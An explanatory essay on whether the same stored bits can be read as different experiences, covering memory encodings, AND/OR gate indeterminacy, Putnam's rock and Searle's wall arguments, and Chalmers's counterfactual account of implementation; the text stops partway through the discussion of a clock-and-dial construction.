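# Can the same stored data be read as different experiences? Encodings, static disks and simulated minds

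## Bits, encodings and the question of where a simulated experience is

A computer's memory holds physical states, such as small electric charges, which people interpret as numbers, text, pictures or simulations by following agreed rules. Under different rules, the same charges would stand for something else. This hardly matters for most purposes, because everyone who uses a machine follows the same rules. It starts to matter if computers can simulate brains and simulated brains can have experiences, meaning states that feel like something from the inside, such as pain or seeing red. Do the charges then determine whether the simulation contains an experience, and which one? This problem in the philosophy of mind and the theory of computation owes much of its present form to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued around 1990 that almost any physical object carries out almost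 any computation under a suitable interpretation.

### How a memory comes to hold bits

A bit is a choice between two values, written 0 and 1. Storing one requires a physical object with two states that a circuit can reliably distinguish, and a convention about which state to call 1. In DRAM, the working memory of most computers, each cell stores a bit as the presence or absence of charge in a capacitor. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) describes the choice of whether charge means 1 or 0 as "an arbitrary convention" that depends on the manufacturer's circuit design. Cells that store 1 as charge are called true cells, and those that store 1 as the absence of charge are called anti cells.

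Commercial memory chips use both kinds of cell. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025) reports tests on 96 chips from the three major manufacturers: two used only true cells, while the third alternated between true and anti cells from block to block within the chip. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) sampled 50 rows in one memory module and found 30 rows of true cells and 20 of anti cells. A program that writes a 1 to two places in such a module may leave charge in one and none in the other, and in normal use software cannot detect the difference. It shows only when errors occur, as *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* (2020) explains. Capacitors leak, so the chip restores their charge about every 32 or 64 milliseconds. If the refreshing stops, charged cells drain, so true cells lose their 1s and anti cells lose their 0s.

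Other media use other conventions. In the flash memory of a USB stick, electrons trapped on an insulated gate mean 0 and their removal means 1, according to *In Search of Lost Data* (2025). *On Runlength Limited Codes for BICM Systems* (2026) describes how magnetic hard disks typically record a 1 as a change in the direction of magnetisation along the track and a 0 as no change. No single magnetised spot holds a bit by itself, so reversing every magnet on the track would leave the data unchanged.

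A rule that assigns symbols or meanings to physical states is an encoding, and "charge is 1" is about as simple as encodings get.

### One byte, several readings

A byte is eight bits. Suppose the engineer's convention is settled and a memory holds the byte 01000001. Read as a binary number, where each place is worth twice the place to its right, this is 64 + 1, or 65.

Cerf (1969), in *ASCII format for Network Interchange*, suggested that computers on a network exchange text in the ASCII code, which gives each character seven bits, inside a byte whose first bit is always 0. In that code a capital A is 1000001, so the full byte is 01000001. The document does not define how to record the code in a physical medium, and it gives the printed symbols no specific meaning beyond the one "understood by the users".

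Read as a pixel in a grey picture, the byte is one of 256 shades, but which one depends on a further convention. In the TIFF image format, as defined in *TIFF Revision 6* (1992), a header field sets whether 0 is black or white. If 0 is black, 65 is about a quarter of the way to white, so the pixel is dark grey. Making 0 white instead turns the pixel light grey and the whole picture into its negative.

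The same byte value can even play two roles in one PNG image file. Four-byte labels mark the parts of the file, and W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* explains that the designers picked values that look like words when read as text. The label for the image data is IDAT, and its third byte is 65, which stands for the letter A. A grey pixel in the decompressed picture can also have the value 65. Programs must treat the label as a fixed binary value, not as text, so the A is there for the convenience of people who inspect the file.

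The number, the letter and the shade of grey are readings of the byte. A reading is what a memory or process amounts to under one encoding, and a decoder is the procedure that turns physical states into a reading. A text editor contains one decoder for this byte and an image viewer contains another. In *Existence as Ascription*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) observed that people can view storage locations as bit patterns, numbers or text, but also as temperatures, sensations, moods and beliefs, and that different observers will generally choose differently. This is much more troubling for experiences than for letters and grey dots, because a memory might contain agony under one encoding and contentment under another, with nothing in the hardware to determine which reading is correct.

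### Memory states, logs, programs and runs

A disk can hold a simulation in more than one form, and confusing these forms easily leads to mistakes in arguments about stored minds. The physicist Cristi Stoica provides a convenient notation in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (2023). A memory of n cells has 2ⁿ possible states, one for each string of n zeros and ones. A fixed rule F takes each state to its successor. If the machine starts in state s₀ and nothing interferes, it passes through s₀, F(s₀), F(F(s₀)), and so on.

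A memory state is the contents of the memory at one moment, so it is a single string. A log is a stored record of every state in the sequence. A program with its starting state is a description of F plus s₀, from which a machine could produce the whole sequence, even if none has done so yet.

In a toy machine with three cells, F might add one at each step, with 111 going back to 000. One memory state is 010. A log of the first four states is 000, 001, 010, 011. The program with its starting state is the instruction "add one" and the string 000. Anyone who has the program can work out the log, but the log is not enough to work out the program, because a machine that counts to three and then stops goes through the same four states. The log shows what F does to three of the eight possible states, but not to the other five. A memory of only 1,000 cells has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, so no log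 that anyone could store would cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

A run is the sequence of states a machine passes through as each state produces the next. A log may list the same states in the same order, but no entry in it produces the next. If an engineer changes 001 to 101 halfway through a run of the counter, the next state is 110, but if she makes the same change in the log, the next entry is still 010. A program is also different from a run. A comment in the forum thread *Is it still conscious if I simulate step t1* points out that behaviour such as calculating a square root or being conscious belongs to the machine executing the program, though people commonly attribute it to the program.

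Stoica's notation can describe a machine that is switched off. The machine's state s satisfies F(s) = s, so it has a history of a kind, in which the same state repeats forever. That history is very different from a brain's, even if that state happens to be a log of a brain's history.

### Why a simulated brain might have experiences

This bears on experience only if there is reason to think that computers could host it. Computational functionalism offers a reason, because it holds that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind, whatever the material. Functionalist views in general define a mental state by its role, meaning its causes, its effects and its interactions with other mental states. The computational version adds that these roles are computational. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces this version to work Putnam published in 1960 and breaks it into three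 claims that a critic can attack separately: the relevant dynamics of the brain are computable in principle, simulating them is feasible on hardware that someone could physically build, and the simulation preserves whatever functional organisation mental states depend on.

Many people resist the last step because, they say, a simulation is not the thing it simulates, and a simulated brain merely describes a brain. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) counts this objection among the most persistent in the field. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts part of it. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) compares thinking with digestion. A stomach carries out some computation, as every physical system does, but a computer could carry out the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation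 is not what makes the process digestion. He argues that minds are different because mental properties depend on the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, not on what the parts are made of. A computation specifies such a pattern, so in his view a machine that has the pattern also has the mind.

The usual argument that experience depends on the pattern is the fading-qualia thought experiment, in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that do the same job. The person goes on talking and acting as before and never reports a change, and it would be strange if their experience had faded without their noticing. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* also uses a thought experiment, and concludes that sufficiently detailed and accurate simulations of humans would be conscious to the same degree as humans. But the essay *Digital people* points out that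 the fading-qualia argument covers only a silicon system with exactly the functionality of the original brain, and draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's work on metabolism to ask whether such a replacement is possible. The puzzles about stored data are hardest for someone who accepts computational functionalism despite this doubt.

### Implementation as a mapping

If the right computation is enough for a mind, we need to know what it takes for a physical system to carry out, or implement, a computation. Chalmers defines implementation for a simple abstract machine with internal states, inputs, outputs and a table of rules of the form "in state S with input I, go to state S′ and give output O′". A physical system implements the machine if there is a mapping f from the system's physical states, inputs and outputs to the formal ones that meets the following condition for every rule.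 Whenever the system is in a physical state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes it to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

An encoding such as "charge is 1" is already a mapping of this sort for a single cell. The definition adds a requirement about how the system behaves. This condition covers every rule, including those the system never uses, so it depends on counterfactuals, which are facts about what the system would have done had its state or input been different. For computations whose states have many components, Chalmers also requires each component to be mapped separately, and he suggests that each should normally correspond to a distinct region of the system. A laxer definition could require only that the states that actually occur line up with the formal states in the right order. Far more things would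 then count as implementing any given computation, and much of the dispute is about whether anything justifies the stricter requirement.

### The two questions

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* describes the complete log of a brain simulation, saved on a hard disk that nobody runs. The case raises the questions of whether the physical system determines which reading of the data is correct, and whether data that nothing is processing can have experience at all.

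Chalmers answers yes to the first question, writing that whether a given system implements a given computation is "entirely objective". But one system usually implements several computations at once (his own desktop computer was running a text editor and a clock), so the physical facts determine a set of correct readings rather than just one. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, defend a similar answer with the example of a transistor. Calling a high voltage "1" is a convention, but once engineers have settled what counts as high, the device alone determines whether that voltage opens a gate. Chalmers's definition implies that the answer to the second question is no. A disk on a shelf may hold a record of every state of a simulated brain, but no state on it causes the next, so it does not implement the brain's computation.

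In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) sees no principled point at which a decoding becomes too complicated to count, so he accepts every mathematically possible decoding. Nothing about the hardware then makes one reading the correct one. He also treats a recorded book or film like a live simulation, so he does not require any processing. His view therefore allows the same static disk to be read as different experiences, though he does not think the mind is in the disk. He holds that minds exist as abstract relationships, much as Plato thought numbers do, and that a robot, a simulator or a book "is just a way of peeking at them".

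These two views give opposite answers to the two questions, but other views need not. Searle would answer no to both. As Ma and Kanai summarise him, he denies that physics contains any computational symbols for an observer to discover, and he ties consciousness to the biological causal powers of the brain. Someone could also consistently answer yes to both, by holding that the simplest decoding of a disk is the correct one, so that the physical layout determines it, and that a complete log under that decoding is enough for experience. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering takes part of this position by giving simpler interpretations more weight, although its author regards the weights as part of an ethical judgement and denies that there is any deeper fact for them to track.

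## A logic gate and a memory with 0 and 1 exchanged

The question of which reading is correct arises even for a single logic gate, a component that takes one or more bits as input and gives one bit as output. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate G with two inputs. Every voltage in it is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. The first three columns of the table give this behaviour in volts, and the last two give the same rows under the two possible encodings.

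| Input 1 (V) | Input 2 (V) | Output (V) | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0.2–0.7 | 1.0–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 1.0–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high is 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so G is an AND gate. If low is 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so G is an OR gate. Stoica gives an everyday version with two push-buttons and a light bulb wired in series. "The bulb is lit if both buttons are on" describes an AND, and "the bulb is dark if either button is off" describes an OR. Both sentences are true of the same circuit. Fresco and colleagues credit the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz with giving essentially the same example as theirs in about 1950.

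Fresco and colleagues call the list of physical inputs and outputs, here the three columns of voltages, the gate's grounding function. A labelling is that list with the physical quantities replaced by labels, consistently, so that the same voltage range never gets a 1 in one row and a 0 in another. A system is multiply specifiable if its grounding function has at least two labellings that use the same labels but give different outputs for at least one input. G meets this definition, because the input 0, 1 gives 0 under the AND labelling and 1 under the OR labelling. Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which of the two functions G computes. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, call computation indeterminate whenever a fixed physical system could be computing several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which.

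We can freely choose only the labels. Choosing a grounding function means making a scientific hypothesis about how the system behaves, which we can refute with a voltmeter. Without this restriction, every physical system would count as performing every computation, which is the problem with the rock in the next section.

### Functions that survive the exchange

Exchanging 0 and 1 throughout the truth table for AND gives the table for OR, so each function is the dual of the other. The dual of XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is the function that gives 1 when the inputs match.

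Some functions, which logicians call self-dual, stay the same when 0 and 1 are exchanged. NOT is a simple example. It turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so swapping the symbols gives the same two rules in the opposite order. A majority vote among three bits is also self-dual, because swapping the symbols in all three votes also swaps the winner.

Fresco and colleagues state as a theorem that a circuit whose parts all compute self-dual functions computes a self-dual function itself, so it is not multiply specifiable. Inverting all the inputs of a self-dual part inverts its output, so when all the circuit's inputs are inverted, each part passes an inverted value to the next, through to the end of the circuit. A self-dual circuit can also be built from parts that are not self-dual. For example, a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, is not self-dual, but joining its two inputs into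 one turns it into a NOT gate, which is.

This immunity becomes rarer as the number of inputs grows. A function of n bits needs an output for each of 2ⁿ input combinations, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such functions. In a self-dual function, the output for any combination fixes the output for the combination with every bit inverted, so only half of the outputs can be chosen freely. That leaves 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹ self-dual functions. With two inputs, one function in four is self-dual, and with five inputs it is one in 65,536. Fresco and colleagues use this result against the objection that only small toy systems are ambiguous, and they point out that a typical neurone has several thousand inputs.

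The count weights every function equally, but engineers do not pick functions at random. The circuit that adds three bits, which is the basic unit of computer arithmetic, has two outputs. The first is 1 when most of the inputs are 1, and the second is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Both outputs are self-dual functions, so the circuit still adds three bits when the labels 0 and 1 are exchanged.

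### Eight readings of one device

Fresco and colleagues give a voltage range the same label on every wire of G, but Stoica does not need such a rule because the inputs and output of his device are different kinds of object. Input p is a knob with positions a and b, input q is a switch with positions c and d, and output r is a pointer with positions x and y. The pointer goes to y when the knob is at b and the switch is at c, and to x otherwise. Treating the device as a logic gate requires deciding which position of each part counts as true. There are eight possible labellings, and each gives a different function.

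| Knob position that counts as true | Switch position that counts as true | Pointer position that counts as true | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | d | y | p AND NOT q |
| b | d | x | NOT p OR q |
| b | c | y | p AND q |
| b | c | x | NOT p OR NOT q |
| a | d | y | NOT p AND NOT q |
| a | d | x | p OR q |
| a | c | y | NOT p AND q |
| a | c | x | p OR NOT q |

Stoica considers all eight equally valid. Mixed conventions also work in practice, as in the memory chips that have both true cells and anti cells.

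However, no relabelling can make this device an XOR gate. In every row of the table, one combination of inputs gives one result and the other three give the opposite, whereas XOR gives each result for two combinations. The blogger Wyrd Smythe, in *Interpreting AND as OR*, makes the same point about a gate like G in a reply to the computer scientist John Mark Bishop, who used the AND/OR ambiguity in a 2009 paper arguing that computers cannot feel pain. Smythe also suspects that only one of the two readings would make sense to someone who examined the entire circuit around the gate.

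### Inverting a whole machine

That suspicion is wrong if the exchange covers the entire circuit. Suppose a machine takes a memory containing the string x to one containing f(x), according to its designer, who reads high as 1. A second observer reads every cell the other way. When the second observer finds x in the memory, the designer finds NOT x, meaning x with every bit inverted. The machine then goes to the state that the designer calls f(NOT x), and the second observer reads this as NOT f(NOT x). So where the designer sees a machine that computes f, the second observer sees one that computes

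g(x) = NOT f(NOT x).

If f is the AND of two bits x and y, then g is NOT (NOT x AND NOT y), which is OR. The formula is a special case of Stoica's condition for two machines to be copies of each other under a change of names. If α is the change of names and F is the original rule, the new rule F′ must satisfy F′(α(s)) = α(F(s)) for every state s.

The second observer never makes a false prediction, even about states the machine will never be in, because the formula covers those too. The exchange also meets Chalmers's strict conditions for implementation, because it is consistent with every rule of the machine and maps each memory cell separately. A critic who rejects other mappings as far-fetched can't reject this one for that reason.

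For example, here are four successive states of a four-bit version of the add-one counter under both encodings, with the strings read as ordinary binary numbers.

| Voltages of the four cells | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| low, high, low, high | 0101 = 5 | 1010 = 10 |
| low, high, high, low | 0110 = 6 | 1001 = 9 |
| low, high, high, high | 0111 = 7 | 1000 = 8 |
| high, low, low, low | 1000 = 8 | 0111 = 7 |

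The up-counter has become a down-counter. Inverting four bits turns a number n into 15 − n, so the formula gives g(n) = 15 − ((15 − n) + 1) = n − 1, with 0 followed by 15.

A diagram of the counter has sixteen dots, one for each physical state, with an arrow from each dot to the next. The arrows form a single closed ring. Exchanging 0 and 1 changes the number written beside each dot but moves no arrow, so both observers have the same ring of sixteen states and disagree only about which number labels each state.

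The exchange can also change a number's sign. Computers usually store negative whole numbers in a format called two's complement, in which the leftmost of four bits counts for −8 instead of 8. In this format 0101 is still +5, but exchanging its 0s and 1s gives 1010, which is −8 + 2, or −6. Stoica mentions the general rule for changing a number's sign in this format, which is to flip every bit and add 1. Flipping the bits without adding 1 therefore turns n into −n − 1, so every number from 0 to 7 changes places with a negative one, and no whole number stays the same.

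The designer's reading seems to be the real one because, according to Stoica, we anchor it in the user interface. A counter's display has circuits that respond to low, high, low, high by lighting up the shape of a 5. The second observer has to say that these circuits show the figure 5 when the memory holds 10. This is an odd way to build a display, but it describes the wiring accurately.

### A register called "reward"

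An invented example, with no source in the literature, shows what this could mean for experience. A program simulates an animal and stores a four-bit two's complement number in a register, a small memory that the programmer has named "reward". The programmer intends positive values to go with pleasure and negative ones with pain. The register's cells are low, high, low, high, so it holds +5 if low means 0 and high means 1, and −6 if the two are exchanged. Is the simulated animal in pain?

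Whether the register records pain depends on what the rest of the program does with it. Suppose the animal repeats its last action if the leftmost cell is low and avoids that action if the cell is high. The programmer would say that the animal repeats whatever earns a positive number. With 0 and 1 exchanged, the same animal repeats whatever earns a negative number and avoids whatever earns a positive one, so −6 has the same effect that +5 had under the programmer's encoding. A functionalist who defines pain by its causes and effects, including avoidance, finds no pain under either encoding.

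To get pain by exchanging 0 and 1, someone would have to read the register one way and the rest of the program the other way. This hybrid description falsely implies that the animal will avoid an action it repeats. The word "reward" does not support this reading either, because the programmer chose that name and it has no effect on the voltages.

This answer assumes that an experience depends on its role in the whole system. Philosophers who write about computational indeterminacy disagree about what determines which function a single gate computes, and their answers have different implications for the register.

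### Facts outside the machine

The philosopher Oron Shagrir thinks that content, meaning what the voltages represent, determines which function a gate computes. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a comment on Frances Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation*, describes a gate S that connects two touch sensors to a robot arm. The output of S is low only when both inputs are low. In one set-up, high voltages stand for pressure on the gripping surface, and the arm moves when either sensor is touched. In the other, low voltages stand for pressure, and the arm moves only when both sensors are touched. We would explain the first arm's behaviour by saying that S computes OR, and the second's by saying that it computes AND. S is the same gate in both set-ups, so the facts that make one explanation right and the other wrong must lie at least partly outside it. Shagrir suggests that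 they are facts about content.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan accepts that outside facts matter, but says they are causal facts about how the sensors deliver voltages to S, not facts about representation. S's internal causal organisation then determines how it responds. She argues that specifying what S does under each input voltage fully settles its computational description. People may also say that a voltage represents pressure, but she considers this a gloss with no explanatory role.

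Egan seems right about the arm, since the wiring is enough to explain why it moves. Her reply is less convincing about the function. A complete account of S in volts fits AND and OR equally well, so if that account leaves nothing open, the difference between AND and OR cannot be part of the computational description. Shagrir had already made this point. Egan's theory explains a system's abilities by the mathematical function the system computes, and if the theory cannot distinguish OR from AND, that function looks like a gloss as well.

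Both answers are about functions, and either is hard to extend to experience. If the surroundings decided which experience a simulated brain had, two physically identical computers could differ in what they felt because of what someone had plugged into them. A simulation with no sensors or motors would have no surroundings of the right kind. For a computer, we could at least ask the designer which voltage was supposed to be 1. For a brain, there is "no Designer to interview, no blueprint to consult", as the philosopher Daniel Dennett noted in a passage quoted by Fresco and colleagues. He was discussing which physical changes count as input to a brain and which as interference.

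Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The Determinacy of Computation*, argues that a physical system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed labelling scheme, and that this is all computational explanation needs. A relative identity may well be enough for explanations in computer science, but it seems far too weak for pain, since whether the animal is suffering should not depend on which scheme somebody else picks.

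### Physical properties alone, or nothing

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, argues that a device's own physical behaviour settles what it computes, before anyone interprets it in terms of logic. He agrees that nothing in a gate's voltages makes it an AND gate or an OR gate, but he thinks that is a question about logic. Suppose one gate gives 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts, and another gives 0 volts only when both inputs are 0 volts. Either could serve as an AND gate in a suitable machine. But when one input is 0 volts and the other is 5, the first gate gives 0 volts and the second gives 5. Dewhurst thinks this physical difference is enough to make their computations different, without any decision about which voltage is 1.

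So the register would have one computational description, in volts. Fresco and colleagues object that, on this view, an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would no longer compute the same function, and neither would two electrical gates that worked at 0–10 volts and at 50–100 volts. Dewhurst concedes that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent, since no two are physically identical. He is unsure how best to respond, but suggests letting the relevant experts decide which properties matter, so that voltage might count and temperature might not. He notes that biologists do much the same when they treat different hearts and arteries as instances of one mechanism.

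A computational functionalist could hardly pay this price, since silicon and neurons could then never carry out the same computation.

Fresco and colleagues take the opposite view, that nothing settles which function G computes, and they do not think this needs a solution. Describing G as computing "AND or OR" would predict its behaviour perfectly well, but they think it would end the inquiry too soon. To say which function matters in a given animal, a scientist should look at the neighbouring parts.

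Their main example is a neurone that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. Its cell body adds signals. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so if the signals are labelled as logarithms, the same cell body multiplies. Whether the signals are logarithms depends on the cells that supply them. People have long used this kind of ambiguity. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out that a slide rule physically adds two lengths, while its user reads off a product because the scale is logarithmic. Fresco and colleagues speculate that brains may benefit similarly, by using one structure for several tasks.

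The indeterminacy is harmless in these cases because nothing important depends on whether a gate is "really" an AND gate. But if experience depended on the answer, there would be no fact about whether the simulated animal was in pain. Someone who agrees with Fresco and colleagues about gates can avoid this result by denying that experience depends on the labels.

### One causal pattern under both labellings

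Structural views of computation give a reason for that denial. On these views, what a system computes depends on the pattern of causes and effects among its states. Papayannopoulos and colleagues distinguish two steps in describing a physical system as a computer. The first is to group physical states into types, for instance by treating everything from 4 to 10 volts as one type. The second is to interpret the types, for instance as true and false. The AND and OR readings of a gate differ only in the second step, and "from a functional point of view" there is no difference between them. If experience depends on the causal pattern, it cannot differ between the two readings either. The up-counter and the down-counter were the same ring of sixteen states with different labels, and a simulated brain with all its bits inverted is likewise the same brain with different labels.

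Doherty (2021), in *Computational Individuation*, argues that this position has an absurd consequence. If structure is all there is to a digit, and exchanging 0 and 1 leaves the structure unchanged, then 0 and 1 have the same structure and must be the same digit. Her proof treats NOT as a mapping from the set of digits to itself. The mapping is one-to-one and preserves the operations in the sense that NOT (x AND y) equals NOT x OR NOT y, while NOT (x OR y) equals NOT x AND NOT y.

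The proof works only if AND and OR may change places along with the digits. A machine that consists of G alone has no second gate for G to change places with. Its pattern distinguishes the two voltages, because one is the output in three rows of the table and the other in only one. Exchanging 0 and 1 leaves a circuit's table unchanged only if the circuit is self-dual, and self-dual circuits have a single reading, so no circuit has both two readings and interchangeable digits.

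Doherty and Dewhurst (2022), in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, offer a defence that also covers interchangeable digits. They compare 0 and 1 with i and −i, the two square roots of −1. Swapping i and −i throughout the complex numbers preserves their whole structure, but mathematicians do not conclude that i equals −i. Drawing on the early work of the mathematician David Hilbert, Doherty and Dewhurst reject the principle that things with all the same properties must be one thing. On this view, a computer needs two distinct states, but there need be no fact about which one is really 1.

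This settles the case where 0 and 1 are exchanged, at least for a functionalist, but it does not guarantee one experience per machine, because the grouping of physical states can also vary. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes a gate with three output levels. It gives more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if at least one input is below 2.5 volts, and something in between otherwise. It is an AND gate whether 1 means "above 5 volts" or "above 2.5 volts". But when both inputs and the output are 3 volts, the first grouping gives 0, 0 → 0 and the second gives 1, 1 → 1.

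Renaming 0 and 1 does not, in general, turn one of these readings into the other. The first grouping counts inputs of 1 volt and 3 volts both as 0, while the second gives them different values. The two readings therefore pick out different causal patterns, both of which are real. Shagrir argues that if the right computation is enough for a mind, then a large enough machine made of such gates could have two minds at once, one seeing a wholly red ball and the other a wholly blue one.

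Chalmers accepted that one piece of matter could host more than one mind, giving the example of a powerful future computer running two AI programs. Shagrir finds this consequence harder to accept, because the additional minds would be deluded about the world and would have no effect on anything. But his construction needs gates that respond differently to three voltage levels. The table for G has only two levels, so there is no second way to group them.

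## A rock that can be mapped onto any computation

G has only two voltage levels, so there is just one way to group them. A rock has an astronomical number of physical states, and no engineer has specified how to group them. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam used this freedom to argue for a theorem, which Stoica quotes: "Every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton." An open system, such as a rock, is one that its surroundings can affect. If carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind, then the rock has every mind that a computation could produce. Putnam had helped to found functionalism, but he took this result to show that its computational version could not be the basis of a theory of mind.

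### Putnam's construction

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam begins with automata that take no input, so the current state alone determines the next one. His example has two states, A and B, and each always leads to the other. If it starts in A, its first seven states are ABABABA.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, works through the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. He starts with the rock's maximal states, which are its physical states specified in full detail. Putnam holds that the rock is never in the same maximal state twice, because radiation and gravity from changing objects around it act on it like the signal from a clock. Chalmers suspects that such signals could sometimes cancel out, but he grants the principle because the theorem would still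 be alarming if it covered only objects that never repeat a state.

The next step is to divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let s₁ be the set of maximal states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. No state recurs, so the sets do not overlap, and at every moment the rock's state belongs to exactly one of them.

Finally, let a be the set of all states in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let b be the set of all states in s₂, s₄ or s₆. If we map a to A and b to B, the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which is the automaton's run. The last column of the table uses the same seven sets for a different automaton, a traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red.

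| Minute starting at | Set of rock states | Two-state automaton | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | red |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | green |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | amber |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | red |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | green |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | amber |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | red |

A computer that simulates a brain without outside input is also an automaton of this kind, if we give each complete state of its memory a single name. So we could map the rock onto the whole run by cutting the seven minutes into one slice for each step of the simulation, using shorter slices for a longer run.

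Stoica compresses the mapping into one line. If f(t) is the rock's physical state at time t, measured in steps, and S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on are the successive states of the automaton, then the mapping α takes a physical state s to

α(s) = S⌊f⁻¹(s)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. In words, find the time at which the rock was in state s, round it down to a whole step, and look up what the automaton was doing at that step. The formula makes it obvious how little the rock contributes. It tells the time, and the list of automaton states has to come from somewhere else.

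Chalmers does not rely on many people's first objection, that a and b are absurd states because the members of each set have nothing in common except their place in Putnam's scheme. He doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude a and b, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. Another objection is that one formal state corresponds to many physical ones, but Stoica points out that the same is true of real computers, since a memory cell is never exactly full or exactly empty of charge. The mapping also does not change with time, although it can look that way. The sets s₁ to s₇ are fixed collections of physical states, and the clock times only pick them out.

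### Searle's wall

In his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle said that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever the brain runs. He repeated the claim in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He gave no construction as detailed as Putnam's.

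The essay on Reducing Suffering contains a miniature version with five gas molecules. The computation is three successive states of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Five numbers describe the machine at any moment: the symbols on three squares of tape, the machine's internal state and the position of its reading head. Each molecule stands for one of these numbers. For example, if molecule 3 is at position (2.402347, 4.12384, 0.283001) at a given moment, that "means" the third square holds a 0. Fifteen such stipulations, one for each molecule at each of the three moments, are enough to make the gas "run" the machine.

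Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring causal relations among the states of the program. But he did not think this would save the idea that the brain is a computer, since physical states would still count as symbols only if an observer treated them that way. He compared computers with chairs. A natural object might have the shape of a chair, but it doesn't function as one until someone uses it or regards it as a chair.

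Searle seems to concede more than he needs to with this comparison. He accepts that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a run of a text editor, just as we might discover a chair-shaped boulder. A functionalist like Chalmers can let Searle keep the word "computation" for things with users. On Chalmers's view, experience depends on the causal pattern, so if a tighter definition shows that the wall lacks that pattern, the wall is no longer a problem.

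### What the rock would have done

Putnam's argument relies on the laxer definition of implementation, which requires only that the states a system actually goes through match the formal states in the right order. *Computation in Context* (2024) calls this the simple mapping account and describes it as widely rejected.

The rock meets this definition between 12:00 and 12:07. Chalmers's own definition also covers what would have happened in other circumstances, and he finds the rock fails it in two ways.

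First, the rock's transitions between states are unreliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled slightly and gone into physical states that are in neither a nor b, so nothing guarantees that A would still have led to B. Putnam tried to show that each state causes the next. He argued that a mathematically omniscient being who knew the rock's state and boundary conditions could work out how it would develop. But this being would also need to know the boundary conditions at later times, and Chalmers objects that this is cheating, because a state does not determine its successor if the calculation also needs information about everything that will strike the rock in the meantime.

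Second, an automaton may have states that a given run never reaches. Suppose its table also contains the rules "C goes to D" and "D goes to A". The run ABABABA never reaches C or D, so Putnam's construction maps nothing in the rock to them. But a machine that implements this automaton would go to D if it were in C. Putnam has found only the equivalent of a log in the rock, and many different machines could have produced it, as with the log of the add-one counter.

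Putnam had anticipated a worry about counterfactuals, and answered that they depend on how similar other possible worlds are to ours, which is vaguer than the notion they are supposed to clarify. This may be a fair reply to the requirement that B would not have followed if A had not occurred, because we then have to ask what would have happened instead. Chalmers requires something different: in all situations, or perhaps most, in which the system is in a, it goes on to b, regardless of how similar those situations are to the actual one. Laws of nature are general in the same way. If two masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, nobody would call that a law of gravity.

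Tim Maudlin and John Mark Bishop have pressed a different objection, that things a system would have done but never does cannot affect what it feels. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, summarise this as computation being "counterfactually loaded unlike consciousness". If the objection succeeds, functionalists about experience are not entitled to the condition Chalmers uses to exclude the rock.

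### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is easier to meet than it looks. A rock needs only a clock and a dial. The clock can be any part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it, and the dial can be any part that has many possible settings and stays at whichever one it is in. Most physical systems probably contain both. Radioactive decay might provide the clock, and marks on the rock's surface could be the dial.

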